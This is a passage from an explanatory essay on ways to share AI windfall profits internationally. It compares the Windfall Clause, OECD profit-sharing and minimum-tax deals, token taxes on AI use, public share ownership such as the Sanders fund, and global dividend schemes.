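| From 1% to 10% | $1.15 trillion to $11.5 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $11.5 trillion | 50% |

*The Windfall Clause* gives the example of a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. The company owes 1% of about $2.4 trillion of those earnings and 20% of another $2.3 trillion or so, for a total of $488 billion. A company that earned $1 trillion today would owe only about $9 billion, or roughly $1 for each person in the world. The clause therefore raises very little money unless a single company becomes enormous.

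The thresholds also give companies a reason to split up. A company with a profit of $2.3 trillion would owe about $240 billion today, but two companies with half that profit each would together owe about $21 billion. Good drafting could deal with this, and could count a group's worldwide profit so that moving money to a tax haven made no difference. It is harder to stop a company from reinvesting its earnings every year so that it never reports a windfall. In *The Missing Institution*, Anna Yelizarova, a founding researcher of the Windfall Trust, which works on ways to share AI wealth, considers the original clause inadequate for such reasons.

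O'Keefe and colleagues argue that signing the clause need not breach directors' legal duty to shareholders, because American courts judge a promise by its expected cost when the company makes it. They compare the clause to stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which were reasonable pay at the time and later brought him more than $5.3 billion. They put the present cost of signing at about $650 million for a company with a 1% chance of the $5 trillion profit.

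That argument gets weaker as AI improves. If the chance of a windfall were 20%, the same method would give a cost of about $13 billion, which directors would find much harder to justify. The companies most likely to earn a windfall now have the strongest reasons not to sign.

Signing might also put a company at a disadvantage against rivals that had not signed, including Chinese ones, because investors would expect a smaller share of its success. The clause's low rates on profits below 1% of world output limit this effect. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* argues that the clause could move control of perhaps half the profits from investors to the chief executive, who might be even keener to win the race if able to direct that much money towards political causes. An independent trust would reduce this danger if the company could not choose the trustees.

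OpenAI once had a similar arrangement, in which it capped its investors' returns and anything above the cap was to go to its non-profit parent. It removed the cap when it restructured in October 2025, after investors became reluctant to accept it. The non-profit kept about a quarter of the company's shares and can spend the proceeds, but it has no duty to divide them among the world's people. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which lets its directors weigh the public interest against profit but does not require them to give any profit away.

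### Agreements on taxing profits

O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxing a windfall may be better than relying on a private promise, because elected governments would decide how to spend the money. But tax revenue normally stays in the country that collects it. If the United States taxed its AI companies heavily, Ethiopians would benefit only if Congress chose to send some of the money abroad.

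An international agreement can give other countries a right to tax part of the profit themselves. More than 130 countries agreed on such a plan in 2021, in talks led by the OECD. It would have let countries tax a quarter of the profits that the largest multinationals made above a 10% margin, divided in proportion to the sales in each country.

Suppose an AI company makes a profit of $40 billion on revenue of $100 billion. Its profit above the 10% margin is $30 billion, and customers' countries could tax a quarter of that, or $7.5 billion. A country with 0.5% of the sales could tax $37.5 million of that. At a 30% rate, it would collect about $11 million, compared with the $500 million its residents and companies had paid for the AI.

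The plan could not take effect without ratification by the United States, home to many of the companies it covered, and that has not happened. The same deal included a minimum tax of 15% on multinationals' profits. Many countries have adopted this tax, but in January 2026 the participants agreed to exempt American groups from most of its cross-border charges. Poorer countries have since put more hope in a UN tax convention, including a protocol on cross-border digital services. Negotiators are due to finish in 2027, but the United States withdrew from the talks in February 2025.

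Even with a good agreement to share profits, governments still have to find the profits, which companies can shift to tax havens. Chiocchetti and Moreau Kastler (2025) found that when higher commodity prices brought mining and oil companies extra profit, about 20 cents of each extra dollar appeared in affiliates in tax havens. AI companies could probably move a larger share, because they can transfer legal ownership of a model to a subsidiary in a low-tax country, while an oil well has to stay where it is.

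Governments can tax windfalls quickly when voters are angry enough. During the 2022 energy crisis, the European Union introduced an emergency levy on fossil fuel companies' excess profits. It took at least 33% of the part of a company's profits that was more than 20% above its recent average. The Tax Observatory's *When Extractive Profits End up in Tax Havens* (2026) uses this levy as a precedent. A levy on AI profits could follow the same model, but the energy levy was meant to help European households and companies with their bills, so it is a weaker precedent for sharing a windfall across borders than for taxing one.

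### A tax on AI use

A country can tax AI where people use it, without having to find where the profits end up. *Position* proposes a token tax, a percentage of what a supplier charges for tokens. If a Kenyan customer's bill is $1 and the rate is 10%, the supplier pays Kenya 10 cents, even if the model runs in Virginia and the profit ends up in Ireland. The proposal would exempt small AI suppliers and companies that buy AI to produce something else.

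AI companies would have a reason to under-report tokens, so the cloud companies that run the models would count them. If auditors could not confirm the count from outside, they would charge a standard rate for that type of model. As a last resort, they would inspect how the model produces its answers. Only this inspection would work today, and companies would resist it because it exposes trade secrets. Confirming the count from outside is difficult partly because models generate reasoning that users never see.

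Most countries may not need audits this elaborate. Many governments already use suppliers' sales records to charge value-added tax on foreign digital services, and they could charge a higher rate on AI in the same way. In the previous example, the country's customers spend $500 million on AI. A 10% tax on all of that spending would raise $50 million, more than four times what the country would get under the OECD plan.

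However, some or all of that $50 million may come from its own residents. A supplier with large profit margins may absorb part of the tax to keep its customers, and that part moves income from California to Kenya. If competition has pushed the price down to the cost of running the model, the supplier has to pass the tax on. In low-income countries, where a chatbot subscription costs about a quarter of average income, a 10% tax passed on in full would take another 2.5% of income. Some people would stop using AI. A poor country might therefore do better to exempt cheap basic services and tax only the expensive ones.

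Open-weight models create another gap, because a company that downloads a model and runs it on its own servers has no bill to tax. *Position* suggests an international register of advanced chips to find such users, which would need the cooperation of the states that control chip supplies. A tax that pushes people towards free models would still keep some money in the country by reducing payments to foreign suppliers, but it wouldn't raise public revenue from those users.

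The United States would probably retaliate against a token tax. It has threatened tariffs on countries that tax digital services, and Canada dropped its digital tax in June 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks. Suppose a country raises $50 million a year from a token tax and sells $1 billion of goods a year to the United States. A 10% tariff on those goods would come to $100 million. If its exporters had to absorb more than half of that by cutting their prices, the country would lose more than it gained.

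*Position* recommends that groups of countries act together, as the EU did with its data protection law. A group that included India, Brazil and Indonesia would be too large a market for AI companies to abandon, and tariffs on all of the group's goods would affect American importers. But Washington could offer one member a better deal on chips in return for leaving the group.

### Owning shares before the gains arrive

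Taxes and pledges work only if the owners of AI still have to pay once the profits are large. In *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*, Huang and Manning (2025) doubt that they will. By the time mass unemployment makes redistribution urgent, they argue, the people who control AI may be powerful enough to avoid taxes, and everyone else may be too weak to make them pay. People who live on state payments also lose bargaining power, because the government no longer needs their work or taxes.

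Huang and Manning therefore want to spread the sources of income before the gains arrive, which they call predistribution. Besides shares, these sources include skills, electricity, internet access and computing power. They cite the GI Bill of 1944, which gave American veterans education, home loans and business loans rather than a permanent income. People can still lose their shares or businesses, but a government cannot cut off the income from them as easily as it can cut a benefit.

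Several arrangements could spread the shares. A British proposal would let citizens buy government bonds that pay a fixed return plus an "AI dividend". Companies could hand over shares in return for the public research they have used, or for something they need from the state. A trucking company that wanted permission to run driverless trucks, for example, might give shares to the drivers it replaced.

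Huang and Manning also point to Norway, which asserted its rights over North Sea oil early, now taxes it at 78%, and puts the money into a national investment fund. Norway had a claim to the oil because it lay under its own seabed, but Ethiopia has no such claim on a model built in California. A country with a large market could ask foreign companies for shares in exchange for access to it, while a small country would have to buy them.

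Buying enough shares to matter is very expensive. To pay each of Malawi's roughly 22 million people $100 a year from a 5% return, a fund would need about $44 billion, several times the country's yearly output. Buying at the market price also transfers no wealth to the buyer, because the price already reflects the profits investors expect. But the shares would act as insurance, since they gain the most if AI turns out more profitable than expected, which is also when Malawi's workers might need the money most.

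Rich donors could pay for that insurance. Dennis and colleagues suggest that a group of governments buy shares along the AI supply chain and distribute the dividends internationally. This would not discourage investment, because the companies would receive or keep full value for their shares. Whoever manages the shares would have to guess whether chipmakers, model companies or their customers will earn the most, although buying shares in all three would reduce the risk.

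### National funds and the voters who would have to share

The most prominent ownership plans of 2026 are American and would pay Americans. In June, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill for a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock. A 5% yearly payout from the fund would give everyone in America more than $1,000, according to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders). *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a survey that found 69% support for giving half of AI companies' stock to a public fund.

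President Trump has also talked about giving the public shares in AI companies, but Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, noted that no legal mechanism existed to do this. OpenAI has discussed giving the government 5% of the company, according to a Financial Times report covered in BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026). At a valuation of $850 billion, paying out 5% of that stake's value each year would give each American about $6 a year. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that such companies want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own trouble making a profit.

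The Sanders plan might discourage investment more than a purchase at market prices would. A one-time tax cannot change what investors have already spent, but they may expect Congress to impose another. Much of the fund's dividend would come from customers abroad, so the plan could narrow inequality inside the United States without helping those customers' countries. It would also give American voters a direct interest in high AI profits and a reason to oppose other countries' token taxes.

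Sanders justifies the bill by saying that AI rests on "the collective knowledge of humanity". Yelizarova starts from nearly the same premise and concludes that everyone in the world is owed a share, which fits the premise better than a dividend for Americans alone. Giving a tenth of the Sanders dividend to people in extreme poverty would cost Americans fairly little. Each American would get about $100 less a year, and each of the 811 million recipients would get about $43.

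It is doubtful that voters would accept even that. The survey asked about a public fund in the United States, so it is weak evidence of willingness to pay foreigners. Rich countries also cut their aid by almost a quarter in 2025. Voters might object less to a fixed share written into a fund's rules from the start than to a yearly vote on aid, but no survey mentioned here has tested this.

Company commitments have also been mostly domestic. In its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Anthropic pledged $200 million for research on economic policy and $150 million for a fellowship programme in American communities. It mentions sovereign wealth funds and shared equity as possible responses to unprecedented unemployment, and says the policy's principles should apply globally. In *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI offers research grants of up to $100,000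 and up to $1 million in credits for using its models. It has also proposed a Public Wealth Fund for "every citizen", according to Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*.

### Paying people across borders

Yelizarova proposes a global dividend, a regular payment to individuals from an international fund. The fund could hold shares, receive taxes from governments, or charge companies that replace much of their workforce with AI. AI suppliers would enforce that charge by refusing access to their best models to companies that didn't pay, which would work only if all the suppliers agreed to lose those customers. Payments would start in the poorest communities and extend to others as the fund grew.

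Existing dividends show that the security of payments depends on their legal form. Alaska typically pays each resident $1,000 to $2,000 a year from oil money, but the state can reduce the payment when its budget is short. The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians pays each member $3,000 to $6,000 twice a year from casino profits, and tribal law protects their right to the payments. A global fund would have no state or tribal government of its own, so a treaty or the law of a host country would have to protect recipients.

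People given shares instead of cash may sell them for too little. When Russia handed out vouchers for state companies after the fall of the Soviet Union, many people needed money at once and sold theirs cheaply to brokers, which helped create the oligarchs. A similar scheme in Czechoslovakia went better, which Yelizarova attributes to public information campaigns and a more stable economy. A global fund could avoid the problem by keeping the shares and paying out only the income.

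The fund would also have to choose between paying individuals and paying governments. The $24 payment would total about $3.1 billion a year for Ethiopia's 130 million people. Cash would help families directly, but no family could build a clinic or a power line with its share, while a government could if it spent the money well. Governments that rely on oil revenue often neglect their citizens because they don't need their taxes, and a large income from foreign AI companies could have the same effect.

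Direct payments to individuals avoid corrupt ministries, but a government can still tax them, block them or cut services in response. Outsiders who bypass an elected government also take over some of its decisions. A reasonable compromise would be to pay individuals at first, when the sums are small, and add public investment where governments publish how they spend the money.

Francesco Fuso Nerini, whose ideas Oxford's Environmental Change Institute summarises, proposes paying people for useful work that markets undervalue, such as restoring forests or distributing food. AI and other participants would check the work, and the payments could cross borders. The scheme might appeal to donors who dislike unconditional cash, but it would leave out people who cannot work and give everyone else a reason to exaggerate what they had done.

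The Global Justice Project's *How to Get There* is far more ambitious, proposing global taxes on wealth and income, a world sovereign fund, and payments to each country, based on its population, for investment in health, education and climate. The fund would handle 8% to 10% of world output on average until 2060, compared with less than 0.4% for all development aid and international organisations now. At current output, 8% is about $1,100 per person, nearly as much as Ethiopia's average income. Recent tax negotiations give no sign that governments are close to agreeing on this.

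### Who could start without the others

A single country can put a higher sales tax on foreign AI or invest part of its reserves in AI shares, and a single donor can fund a small cash dividend. A coalition of consuming countries could set a common token tax and share the revenue by population, so that members with few paying users also benefit. These measures don't need American or Chinese consent, although both governments could penalize countries that try them.

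Taxing most of the profits requires the cooperation of the states where AI companies are based. Rivalry makes this harder, because neither the United States nor China wants to tax its own companies more heavily than the other does. The two governments could remove that objection by adopting the same minimum rate and sending a fixed share of the revenue abroad. They would still have to trust each other's accounts. The tax would also fall mostly on American companies, because China's AI companies release much of their technology for free.

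In a June 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for a coalition, beginning with democracies, whose members would share chips and AI's economic benefits and coordinate their support for people who lose their jobs. He would tax AI companies or capital gains to pay for a basic income, but he does not propose a common fund to send that income across borders. He hopes the whole world will eventually join. Until then, the coalition would deny chips to adversaries and deliberately put other countries that stay outside at a disadvantage. This could leave some of the poorest people without a share because of their governments' choices.
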